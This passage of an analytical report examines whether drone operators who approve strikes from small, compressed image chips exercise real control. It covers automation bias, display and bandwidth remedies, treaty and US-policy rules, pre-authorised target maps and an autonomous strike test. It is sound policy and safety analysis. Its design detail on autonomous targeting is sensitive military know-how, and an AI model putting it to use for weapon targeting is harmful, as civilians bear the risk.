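These rates are assumptions, since no experiment has measured them for drone operators. If wrong labels lowered operators' accuracy by only 4 percentage points, as wrong advice did in the veterinary study, operators would reject 76 per cent of false alarms, and 59 per cent of their approvals would be right. If they did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions, their results would be near the bottom row, where the human check hardly improves on the 27 per cent of attacks that would be right if the drone attacked every reported object. Even the operator who rejects 80 per cent of false alarms approves nearly ten attacks on the wrong object. For 90 per cent of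 approvals to be right, an operator would have to reject about 96 per cent of false alarms.

In this example, the operator rejects fewer false targets but still accepts 95 per cent of true ones, so the label has made them worse at telling targets from other objects. If the label had only made them demand less evidence, as the radar analysts apparently did, their acceptance of true targets would have risen too, from 95 to 99.4 per cent by the usual signal detection formula. On average, they would have approved 0.8 more real targets and 14.7 more false ones. A unit that tracked only how many real launchers its operators missed would record this as an improvement.

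## Which displays and procedures restore some of the missing evidence?

An operator may approve a false target because they had too little evidence or because they gave the label too much weight. More imagery helps with the first problem, and asking questions in a different order may help with the second. Both remedies take time, and imagery also uses radio capacity.

The table below covers the remedies that need more data, assuming one drone with its own 50 kbit/s link, 12-kilobyte (kB) chips, and wide images of an area 100 metres square at 1 bit per pixel.

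| Remedy | What it restores | Data and sending time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp crop with a coarse background | Roads, buildings and some of the people nearby | 32 kB, 5.1 s | A working camera; recognition tests on everyday photographs |
| Four chips over several seconds | Movement | 48 kB, 7.7 s | Laboratory tests with ground-level clips |
| New wide image on request | A recent view of the surroundings | 20 to 125 kB, 3.2 to 20 s | A small test on recorded video; designs |
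| Second angle | Features hidden in the first view | 12 kB, 1.9 s, plus flying time | Vehicle identification tests; flights over a mannequin |
| Image age and a map of unobserved areas | Knowledge of the gaps | 0.4 kB, 0.06 s | Arithmetic only |

### A sharp crop on a coarse background

*Onboard ROI selection for aerial surveillance* (Boehrer, Gabriel and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone camera that takes 35 frames of 65 megapixels every second. Software on the drone picks out regions containing objects of interest and sends them at their original resolution and frame rate, along with a shrunken version of the background so the operator can see the context.

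The demonstration showed a considerable saving in bandwidth, but it did not show that the camera would suit a very poor link. The camera produces about 55 gigabits of raw data per second at 24 bits per pixel. Even a single crop of 128 by 128 pixels, compressed to 1 bit per pixel and sent 35 times a second, needs 573 kbit/s. On a 50 kbit/s link, a designer could keep the layout of the picture but not the frame rate.

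*Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* reports crops averaging about 1.4 to 1.5 kilobytes, and sending one or two per second took only 12 to 26 kbit/s. The background video needed 800 kbit/s, so a coarse still every few seconds would have to replace it. The paper offers little evidence that the crops help. An image classifier was slightly less confident about the crops than about the compressed video at the lower rate, and slightly more confident at the higher rate. The classifier had not been trained on aerial images, and nobody checked its answers against correct labels.

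A coarse background also leaves out detail wherever the detector has found nothing. *Towards Live Video Analytics with On-Drone Deeper-yet-Compatible Compression* (2021) notes that detectors miss more objects from high altitude, and that moving objects quickly leave the box drawn around them in the previous frame. Its method finds the road by colour and preserves the detail there, whether or not the detector has found a vehicle. A designer could do the same for the pavements, doorways and bus stops near a truck. This uses more data, but it doesn't depend on the detector finding people.

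### How old is each part of the picture?

*Region of Interest (ROI) Coding for Aerial Surveillance Video* (2018) describes a system that saves data by sending each new piece of ground once and afterwards only moving objects. It needs 1 to 3 megabits per second, at least 20 times what the narrow link can carry, but a designer with less capacity might well copy the idea. The picture on the screen then combines pixels of different ages, so the image of a truck may be one second old and the image of the pavement 30 seconds old. If the software misses a person who walks onto the pavement, the operator still sees it as empty.

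A display can colour each patch of ground by the time since the camera last covered it, and leave unobserved patches grey. For an area 100 metres square, divided into 400 patches of 5 by 5 metres, sending these times takes 0.06 seconds at one byte per patch. The ground station could often calculate them instead from the camera's position and direction.

A map that coloured only the area the camera had covered would be almost entirely grey for a tight chip, which would make it harder to mistake missing information for an empty street. But a coloured patch only shows that the camera pointed there. A person under a tree, or one who covers a single pixel, could still go unseen.

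### Clips, requests and second angles

The minimal-video experiments suggest that the display should alternate successive chips in one place instead of showing them side by side. The drone can capture frames half a second apart, store them and send them more slowly. A set of four chips can include both half-second gaps, which can show how someone's arms move, and a ten-second gap, which is more likely to show whether anyone has left the truck.

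*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes how a person could request more imagery during a river rescue. A drone that detects a possible victim starts tracking them and prompts a person to confirm the sighting. If the victim is partly hidden, the person can request images from other heights and angles. The researchers developed the design with firefighters, but the paper does not measure whether such requests lead to better decisions.

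The image format in the system that El Khoury and colleagues built lets a drone send a coarse picture first and add detail to selected areas later. Sharpening a patch 10 metres square to 5 centimetres per pixel takes about 5 kilobytes, or 0.8 seconds of transmission. The sharpened patch still shows the scene when the camera took the picture, so the display should have separate buttons for requesting a sharper image and a newer one.

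The older vehicle tests showed that a second angle can help a great deal, but getting one takes time. A drone circling 200 metres from a truck at 20 metres per second needs about 16 seconds for a quarter turn. A second drone may already have the right angle, but then someone has to make sure that both drones' images show the same truck. Agrawal and colleagues note that this is harder where satellite signals are weak and positions are inaccurate. If two trucks are parked 10 metres apart, an operator could confirm one using a picture of the other.

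### AeroBelief and the two-image rule

Requiring the detector to recognise a target in two views of the same object can also reduce the false alarms that reach the operator. In the earlier example, only 27 per cent of the detector's reports were right. If its errors in the two views are independent, the share of targets it reports falls from 90 to 81 per cent, but the share of other objects it reports as targets falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent, so 87 per cent of its reports are right. If it makes the same errors in both views, for example because it misreads the same outline, the figure stays at 27 per cent.

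Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AeroBelief*, tested a rule that confirmed an object after two detections within 30 seconds, as long as the detector had not examined an image between them and found nothing. Their program chose which photographs from a drone flight the detector should examine, using a map of roads and buildings for a first estimate of where the object might be. The detector could examine one image at the start and one more for every eight seconds of flight, up to 120. The tests used 2,685 photographs of 20 megapixels each from seven flights, with eight tasks that each involved finding one particular object, such as a vehicle or a farm machine.

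The researchers also counted two-full-image confirmations, a stricter standard under which both photographs had to show the whole object. People checked this afterwards.

| How the program chose images | Images examined | Objects confirmed | Two-full-image confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image until confirmation | 1,762 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Map and image limit | 445 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
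| Map and image limit, updated after each result | 422 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Fixed intervals | 603 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Choosing images well cut the work by 76 per cent without losing a confirmation. It is less clear how far this applies to new objects, because the detector worked from sample pictures the researchers took from the same flights, although they did not count those pictures towards a confirmation. When they tried samples from earlier flights for two of the objects, the program confirmed only one.

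The limit applied to images that a computer on the ground examined, not to images sent by radio. Over a 50 kbit/s link, one 20-megapixel image at 1 bit per pixel takes nearly seven minutes to send, so the program would have to run on the drone. The program had confirmed five of the eight objects after 11 minutes of flight, which is far longer than an operator is likely to have before a strike. No human approved a target or an attack in these tests, so they do not show whether two images would improve an operator's decision.

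In 4,320 searches simulated by Li and colleagues, a rule that accepted a single detection produced false confirmations 30 per cent of the time. A stricter rule required two detections and an estimated probability of at least 95 per cent that the target was in view. This cut false confirmations to 0.7 per cent but raised the average number of observations from 18 to 26.

Repeated errors were harder to stop. In 128 searches with no target, the researchers forced the first eight observations to be positive, and the program falsely confirmed a target in 57. Adding a negative control, a check that should find nothing if the detector is working, removed all 57 false confirmations. But on ordinary searches with a real target, the check also reduced correct confirmations from 1,230 to 1,131 out of 1,728.

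### Answering before the label appears

The ground station can hide the label and score until the operator has recorded what the chip shows. This uses no extra radio capacity. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who saw an anchor before the background information moved 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true answer, while those who saw it afterwards moved 68 per cent. They were estimating quantities, not examining images, so the result supports hiding the label at first but doesn't show how much operators would gain.

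The veterinary experiment is closer to the operator's task. If its small and uncertain differences in accuracy applied to the 67 chips in the earlier example, operators who answered first would approve about two fewer of the 49 false alarms and 0.4 fewer of the 18 targets.

Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step of answering first to slow people down considerably, but found no such delay. The median review took 139 seconds in one group and 152 in the other, and the averages were almost equal. Individual times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. It was clearer that people who answered first liked the system less. They found the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, and rated it much lower for saving time.

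In simulated drone strikes, some people who had first given their own answer still switched when the system disagreed. In the first experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, those who switched were no more confident afterwards (48 out of 100) than before (49). A display that records both answers could flag such a switch as an unresolved disagreement and request another image, instead of accepting the second answer as confirmation.

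In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimates towards the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. An operator with 60 seconds may therefore gain less from answering before seeing the AI's answer than one with several minutes.

The operator could also give a reason for any change. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI output and changed only their confidence, not their classification, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. In a strike, the stated reason could show whether the operator had found new evidence in the picture, such as a launch rail, or had counted the label twice by assuming the software was probably right. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of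 AI in cancer pathology, recommends an independent first reading and lists recording each disagreement with the AI as a common design.

### Rival labels, planted errors and a bystander question

The display could show "truck 0.91, tank 0.07, launcher 0.02" instead of "truck, 0.91". The extra text takes a few milliseconds to send. The longer list may prompt the operator to look for features that separate a truck from a launcher, and the ground station could show stored pictures of both for comparison. But the low scores of the alternatives could also make the first label look more certain. The list may also omit the correct label, such as "ambulance", so the operator needs to be able to answer "something else". The veterinary and drone-strike experiments did not compare one label with several, so they give no estimate of the benefit.

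A unit can test an operator's vigilance by mixing in chips whose labels it knows to be wrong. Test chips stored on the ground use no radio capacity, but at 15 seconds each, 20 of them take five minutes of the operator's time. An operator who rejects 16 of the 20 scores 80 per cent, but with so few chips the true rejection rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. In the earlier example, that range would put the share of approvals that are right between 45 and 81 per cent, so the unit would have to collect results over many shifts to learn much about one operator.

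Test chips must also look like real ones, or operators will learn to spot them. The system must make it impossible for an approved test chip to trigger an attack. Too many test chips could do harm. Veterinary radiologists complained that the AI's false flags took up "time searching for something that [they] ultimately decided isn't there", and operators who expect tests may start to reject real targets. Li and colleagues' negative control had a similar drawback, although it was a check on software.

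A separate question about bystanders makes the operator consider the surroundings as well as the vehicle. It could read "Is anyone within range of the weapon?", with the answers "yes", "no one visible in a recent wide image" and "cannot tell". If the operator has only a tight chip, the correct answer is "cannot tell" unless someone is visible in the crop. The software could block the "no one visible" answer until the operator has opened a recent wide image.

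Asking the question takes a few seconds and uses no data, but sending the image needed to answer it takes 3 to 20 seconds. A second person could answer it while the operator studies the vehicle. The Kabul strike makes the benefit plausible, because the team overlooked a visible child while watching a car. One case can't show how often the question would prevent a death, or how soon people would start answering it out of habit.

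### Sixty seconds at 50 kbit/s

In 60 seconds, a 50 kbit/s link carries 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. If one drone has the whole link and one truck to report, it could divide the time like this:

| Time | What the drone sends | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7.7 s | Four chips | 48 kB | Identify the vehicle and see movement |
| 7.7 to 27.7 s | Wide frame, 100 × 100 m at 10 cm per pixel | 125 kB | Find people and buildings |
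| 27.7 to 39.7 s | Whatever the operator requests | 75 kB | Settle a specific doubt |
| 39.7 to 43.7 s | Lost data again, text records | 25 kB | Allow for a poor link |
| 43.7 to 52 s | One new chip, then two wide frames at 25 cm per pixel | 52 kB | Check what has changed |
| 52 to 60 s | Position updates only | Up to 50 kB | Give the operator time to look and answer |

The operator describes the vehicle from the first four chips before seeing the label, then answers the bystander question from the wide frame. That frame is sharp enough for a person to cover five pixels. The recheck uses coarser frames because they have to be recent. A coarse frame takes 3.2 seconds to arrive, while another at 10 centimetres per pixel would take 20. A pedestrian moves about 4.5 metres, or 18 pixels, between the two coarse frames. If the display aligns the frames and alternates between them, that movement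 may reveal someone who looks like a speck in either one.

Suppose the operator approves at 60 seconds and the weapon takes another 20 to arrive. The drone took the last wide frame at about 49 seconds, so that frame is 31 seconds old at impact, and a pedestrian could have walked 44 metres since then. The first wide frame would be 72 seconds old, long enough to walk about 100 metres. The recheck is clearly worth sending, at 52 kilobytes, but it can't guarantee that the street is empty at impact. If the weapon can still break off its attack, the drone should keep sending frames, since the link can carry six more coarse ones while the weapon is on its way.

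The plan requires an unshared link. If ten drones share the link, each gets 37.5 kilobytes, enough for three chips or for one chip and one coarse wide frame. Even on an unshared link, 67 reports would take 67 minutes.

It also isn't clear whether an operator can use all this in a minute. The veterinary radiologists typically spent more than two minutes on a single X-ray, though they had 33 findings to consider. A trial would have to compare the full plan with a single chip and count wrong approvals, missed bystanders and rejected targets. Extra pictures could improve those numbers, or they could leave the operator less time for each one and more reason to rely on the label.

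### When the operator cannot tell

Kumar, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2023), in *UAV Routing for Enhancing the Performance of a Classifier-in-the-loop*, give the operator three possible answers: target, not a target, or more information needed. They model how long a drone should stay at each place, and assume that after *d* seconds the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 − ½ × exp(−√(*d* / τ)),

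where τ sets how slowly the place gives up its information. If τ is 10 seconds, the operator is right 82 per cent of the time after 10 seconds and 93 per cent after 40. This is an assumption, not a measurement, and it only suits doubts that more watching can settle. The formula always climbs towards 100 per cent, but an operator could watch a closed van all day without learning who is inside.

The right response depends on what evidence is missing. It makes sense to wait if the situation is likely to change, for example if a bus is about to collect the people in a queue, and to look again if a new angle or a sharper image could answer a particular question. If neither would help and no other source can settle the doubt, the drone should abandon the attack or keep watching.

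Showing the operator more pictures can make a wrong approval more likely if a single approval is enough. Suppose an operator has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a farm trailer from any one picture. Over three independent pictures, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. The display should keep the earlier doubts on the screen, and the operator should approve only if the new picture resolves them.

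An "unable to judge" button is useful only if pressing it stops the attack. Suppose the operator can't judge 30 of the 67 chips, and these have the same mix of targets and false alarms as the rest. If the drone attacks unless the operator rejects the target, it will attack about 22 wrong objects and 8 real targets. If it attacks only when the operator approves, it makes none of those 30 attacks. The drone must also hold its fire when no answer arrives, because jamming can block a rejection as easily as an approval.

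Under this default, the eight real targets may escape, and a launcher that escapes may fire. A strict version of Li and colleagues' program, which chose a drone's next move in simulated searches, gives an idea of how often a rule against acting without enough evidence can lead to failure. It acted only when its calculations established the best move. With six calculations allowed per decision, it completed only 450 of 2,160 searches, and with 48 it completed 1,340. More evidence reduces the losses from a safe default, but a unit that loses many targets this way will be tempted to change the default instead.

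Commanders should decide before the flight what a drone will do if a confirmation request goes unanswered, including when its battery runs low. Agrawal and colleagues describe rescue drones that normally fly home when their batteries are low. If a drone has found a sailor who fell overboard, it can instead land on the water and act as a beacon, unless a person overrides this. An armed drone should never be allowed to attack because its battery is low and no one has answered its request.

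Approvals need a time limit too. If jamming delays the operator's approval by 40 seconds, the last wide frame in the plan above will be 71 seconds old at impact instead of 31. The drone should discard an approval that arrives that late and request a new decision with a new picture.

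## Does approval from a still image meet legal and policy requirements?

The treaty articles on choosing and checking targets require the people who plan and approve attacks to verify targets, spare civilians and stop an attack that proves to be wrong. The articles do not require live video, but approving a target from an image chip is lawful only if those people can carry out these duties with the evidence they have.

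### Articles 50, 52 and 57

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. The United States has not ratified it but accepts that some of its rules reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

| Article | Duty | What one tight chip leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt" | Whether an armed man is a fighter, a guard or a farmer |
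| 52 | Attack only military objectives; in doubt, presume that places such as houses and schools have no military use | What people are using a building or vehicle for |
| 57, before an attack | Do "everything feasible" to verify the target; choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm; refrain if the expected harm is excessive | Who is nearby, and which way of attacking would spare them |
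| 57, during an attack | Cancel or suspend it if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive | Anything that has changed since the drone took the picture |

The person who approves a drone strike doesn't need live video, provided that someone has verified the target and considered the people around it. Artillery crews have long relied in a similar way on observers to see targets for them. An image chip can support part of the work of verifying the target and considering the people nearby, and other sources may supply the rest.

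The presumption in Article 52 applies when there is doubt about an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", which includes a farm trailer but not a rocket launcher. If the software labels the trailer "launcher", an operator who trusts the label has no doubt and never applies the presumption, so it protects people near the trailer only if someone questions the label first.

The duty to cancel an attack has a similar gap, because it applies only when a problem "becomes apparent". If the drone sends one chip and then nothing, nobody learns that a bus has pulled up beside the truck. Artillery is lawful even though gunners can't recall a shell, but Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A commander whose drone can still send pictures and break off its attack would struggle to justify not looking again.

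### Does a poor link excuse thin evidence?

Lawyers and governments disagree about what "feasible" requires when the link is bad. When the United Kingdom joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, and that commanders have to decide using the information reasonably available at the time. On this view, jamming is one of those circumstances, so a commander who receives only a chip and examines it carefully has done what was feasible. Otherwise, an army could protect its launchers simply by jamming the other side's video.

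The stricter view gives more weight to the earlier decision to send a drone that depends on a narrow link, because Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. A bad link explains why evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the object more likely to be a launcher. If doubt remains after every feasible check, the presumptions still apply, and the commander has to wait, find another source or give up the attack. Under the British declaration, Article 50's presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains, and it does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The declaration does not narrow the presumption for objects.

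In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the duty to verify targets as high but not absolute. It also said that commanders must set up effective intelligence gathering and have their forces use the available technical means. This standard allows for honest mistakes under pressure, but it gives much less leeway to a force that designs its drones to send too little information to verify a target.

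The stricter view seems right for a parked truck but much less convincing for a launcher about to fire. In many cases, though, the commander doesn't face this choice, because another picture takes little time to send. The coarse wide frame in the earlier example takes 3.2 seconds on an unshared link, or 32 seconds if ten drones share it. A commander can seldom call a 3-second wait infeasible. If the link has failed completely, no further picture can arrive, and the dispute is about whether an approval based on an old chip still counts.

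None of the articles defines doubt as a percentage. When only 27 per cent of the detector's reports are right, as in the earlier example, the label alone plainly leaves doubt, and the operator would need strong evidence in the picture to remove it.

### The US directive

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that version as the most recent in March 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged the department to tighten its definitions. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the best guide to US policy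 in late 2026.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find objects, track them, show them to the operator and guide the weapon to them. A drone that sends a chip and waits for approval is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the operator only glanced at an image 63 pixels across.

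Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and another before use in the field, while semi-autonomous ones do not. A manufacturer could avoid these reviews by adding an approval button, even if operators press it nearly every time. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about autonomous weapons. For chip approval, the main weakness is that the definitions specify who decides but not what that person can see.

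The directive also requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to make displays that trained operators can readily understand. These rules could support a demand for wider or newer images. But "appropriate" has no fixed measure, so a programme office could also decide that an image chip is enough.

If a semi-autonomous armed drone's communications degraded or failed, the original 2012 directive expressly barred it from selecting and attacking a target that no authorised operator had already selected. Human Rights Watch says the 2023 revision does not radically change the policy. The revision requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its operators intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

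Suppose an operator approves a truck from a chip and jamming then cuts the link. Under these rules, the drone may still attack that truck. But if the truck passes behind a warehouse and the drone picks up a similar one on the other side, the drone has selected a new target. The operator can't see the switch, and the software may treat the two trucks as the same one. Complying with the directive then depends on how well the drone can tell them apart.

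### The 2026 weapons talks

Governments have also discussed human control under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a set of elements for a possible future instrument. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

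Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text from the talks affirms the need for human control and judgment to comply with international law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would presumably require more of an operator in a town than of one at sea.

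It is hard to trace how delegates reached the final wording. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows the chair moving the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session. Reuters reports only that Washington wanted flexibility in this area.

Governments read the result differently. Türkiye put on record that the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of the final day. At a meeting the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said states should choose their own methods of control, while Austria said humans must always remain in control. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without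 Agreement?", fits these differences.

The text's description of an autonomous weapon may matter more for image chips than its wording on control. The chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. On this reading, a drone that can select and attack targets alone would probably count as autonomous even on a flight where an operator approves every chip. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. An operator therefore selects a target by approving "the truck in this picture" but not by approving "trucks on this road".

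The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. A proposal by seven countries to begin negotiating a rulebook failed. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The chair's and Human Rights Watch's summaries of the September text include no minimum standard for the images an operator sees, so for now each state sets its own.

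### Distinctive targets in clear areas

The narrowest argument for chip approval covers objects that are unmistakably military, in places that recent intelligence shows to be free of civilians. It has three premises: the law requires verification but not video, a person can recognise the object from a chip, and someone else has reliably established that no civilians are nearby. If all three hold, as with a warship far out at sea, live video would add little to the decision.

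A proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) lends this some indirect support, though it does not endorse image chips. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to ban those that target people directly. These limits would exclude as targets both the armed man at the gate, whose status a chip can't establish, and an ordinary van that fighters have borrowed, which is military only through its use.

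One objection is that an object is distinctive only in comparison with what else is around. A launcher is easy to tell from a family car but may look much like a long farm trailer, so a unit would need to test its operators on the look-alikes found in that area. Another is that "known to be clear" describes the past, and relying on it can go badly wrong, as it did with the old records on the school in Minab. Even a real launcher may have wounded or surrendering crew beside it, whom the law protects.

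The case for approval from a still image is therefore persuasive only where someone has checked the area within the last few minutes and civilians are unlikely to arrive. It is much weaker among roads, farms and houses, where most land wars take place.

### When approval is only a signature

Critics of chip approval say that an operator who cannot see a target's surroundings or movement has no real decision to make. They argue that control requires enough information to disagree with the machine, enough time to consider that information, and a procedure that stops the attack if the operator disagrees. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis of the war in Ukraine, asks at what point human validation becomes "a fiction". Its example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets per week.

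That is one every 50 seconds, day and night. One person could not review them properly, but ten people on duty at all times would have more than eight minutes for each. The volume of targets makes approval meaningless only if the force doesn't provide enough reviewers. Avengers illustrates the problem of too many targets rather than a low-bandwidth link, but an operator with image chips could have both too little time and too little evidence.

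Defenders can answer that a weak check still prevents some deaths. In the earlier example, an operator who rejects 80 per cent of false alarms stops 39 of 49 wrong attacks. Some approvals from live video would also fail the critics' standard, since the team in Kabul watched for eight hours and still misunderstood what it saw.

Both answers concern the identity of the target. They do little to show that approval is a meaningful judgement about bystanders, because even a perfect operator can't assess people outside the crop. An operator who sees one tightly cropped chip may have real, if imperfect, control over whether the drone attacks a launcher or a trailer, but almost no control over whether bystanders are killed.

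The Cipher Brief suggests detecting empty approvals by treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning and regularly auditing how often people overrule the machine. But an approval rate has to be compared with the share of reports that are correct. At the military depot in the earlier example, 95 per cent of reports were right, so a careful operator would approve nearly all of them. In the market town only 3 per cent were right, so an operator who approved 20 per cent would be wrong in most of those approvals, despite rejecting most reports.

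### Carey's maps and programs

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, accepts much of this criticism, but instead of improving individual approval, he argues that responsibility should attach to decisions that commanders can make slowly and with adequate information. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (August 2026), he writes that approving each attack requires a link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He says that approving targets in seconds often means "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

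One of these is the choice of program, which sets the classes of target a drone may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. Commanders of Aegis warships already choose among such settings instead of approving every interception. The other is a map on which commanders divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each one and limit autonomy there for a fixed period. Experts certify how reliably each drone can carry out each program. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified drone may attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, it needs a higher certificate or direct human control.

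The drone carries the map and a clock, so jamming doesn't stop it from applying these limits. When it leaves a cell or the period ends, it switches to its most restrictive mode. Carey also proposes that a drone should not operate autonomously in a cell if navigation errors make its position too uncertain for that cell.

This gives commanders a more considered decision than a glance at a chip, and it records who made it. Carey's argument is stronger against sham approvals than against approval itself. He goes too far in calling a safeguard that survives only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". If a drone cannot attack without approval, a failed link means the force misses a target but harms no civilians. He also acknowledges that nobody can jam the links of fibre-optic drones, and that deliberate approval still works in permissive environments.

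### A civilian enters the cell

Suppose a commander marks a cell measuring 2 kilometres on each side as free of civilians and activates it for 30 minutes. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can cross it in under two and a half minutes. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in 30 minutes, enough to enter from outside and reach the far side. A classification that was correct when the commander signed it can therefore be wrong by the time the drone arrives.

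Carey calls keeping designations right as the battle moves "the real work", but he sets no rule for what a drone should do when a civilian enters an active cell. His automatic switch to a restrictive mode depends only on the drone's movements and the clock, so a civilian crossing the boundary does not trigger it.

If civilians enter a cell independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one enters during *T* hours is

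*P* = 1 − exp(−λ × *T*).

If a civilian enters the cell once every ten hours on average, the chance of one entering during a 30-minute period is about 5 per cent, or about five in every 100 periods. Shorter periods don't reduce the total for the same number of active hours unless someone checks the cell again before each one. Most of these civilians will not be harmed, because the drone attacks only if it finds something it classes as a target. Those at risk are people near a real target and people whose vehicle resembles one.

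Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time. A drone could then cancel its own authority whenever it detects a person or a civilian vehicle, which would at least address Article 57's duty to cancel. But this safeguard would rely on the kind of software that misses small figures, and nobody would check the result. If jamming has cut the link, a distant headquarters that spots a civilian can't warn the drone.

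An operator with a single tight chip probably wouldn't see the civilian either, so relying on a map is only slightly worse than this weakest form of approval. It is much worse than approval by an operator who has a recent wide image. A force could use both a map and an operator, with the map limiting where the drone may attack and the operator approving each target whenever the link allows it. Map-based authority alone is easiest to justify where civilians can't readily enter, such as open sea. It is unsuitable for a road that refugees may use.

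### The Swedish strike test

A Swedish test is a small example of what such a system can do. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which draws on posts and a video by the software company Scaleout Systems, mentions no map but says that people set the mission's parameters.

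According to Tom's Hardware, the drone found several possible targets during BAE's Winter Demo 2026, estimated their positions and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. A person pressed a button to start the system, and a pilot stood by to take over. Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission took less than 320. The drone didn't need a communications link to complete the mission.

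The human decisions came before the search, as they would in Carey's scheme, and nobody had to confirm a chip. The test therefore supports his claim that a drone can work within limits set in advance. It provides much less evidence about civilians, because neither article describes anyone moving into the area. In the two minutes between the end of reconnaissance and the end of the mission, a pedestrian could have walked about 170 metres. The evidence also comes from second-hand reports of a company demonstrating its own product, and no combat use is reported.

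### What an investigator needs

If an approved strike kills civilians, investigators have to reconstruct what the operator could have known. They need the image as it appeared on the screen, including any detail generated by a network at the ground station. They also need the label and score, the time shown beside the image, the actual time of capture, how long the operator looked and the operator's response. Storing these records takes a few kilobytes per target, and the ground station already has nearly all of them.

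The frames the drone did not send are harder to keep. They might show a child who stepped out of view, or reveal that the supposed launcher was a trailer. The low-bandwidth link can't carry the video before the attack, and a drone that dives into its target destroys its own copy. A reusable drone can bring the video back. If the drone can't return, the force could have it send a few wide frames before the attack or use a second drone to film.

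In another Scaleout demonstration, a ground unit that lost its connection stored its detections and sent them when the link returned, according to Tom's Hardware. A system can therefore keep records through a loss of communications, provided the equipment survives. The log should also include detections below the threshold. If the software scored a bystander at 0.4 and did not report them, the log would show that it had detected a possible person.

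These records help to distinguish failures that would otherwise look alike:

| What the records show | Where an investigation would start |
|---|---|
| The chip showed an ambulance's markings and the operator approved | The operator, their training and their workload |
| The full frame showed the markings but the crop removed them | The designers and the commander who accepted the design |
| The display gave the picture's age as 5 seconds when it was 60 | The people who built and tested the display |
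| The software detected a bystander below its threshold | Whoever set the threshold |
| A marked cell contained an inhabited village | The officer who classified the cell |

Carey wants every boundary of a marked area to have an author, a rating, a time stamp and an expiry. Investigators could use those details to answer the last question in the table but none of the others, so a force that adopts his maps still has to keep the images. The September text, according to its chair, includes measures on responsibility and accountability, but negotiators removed the reference to traceability. A state could therefore endorse the text and still use a drone that leaves investigators a single chip or no record at all.
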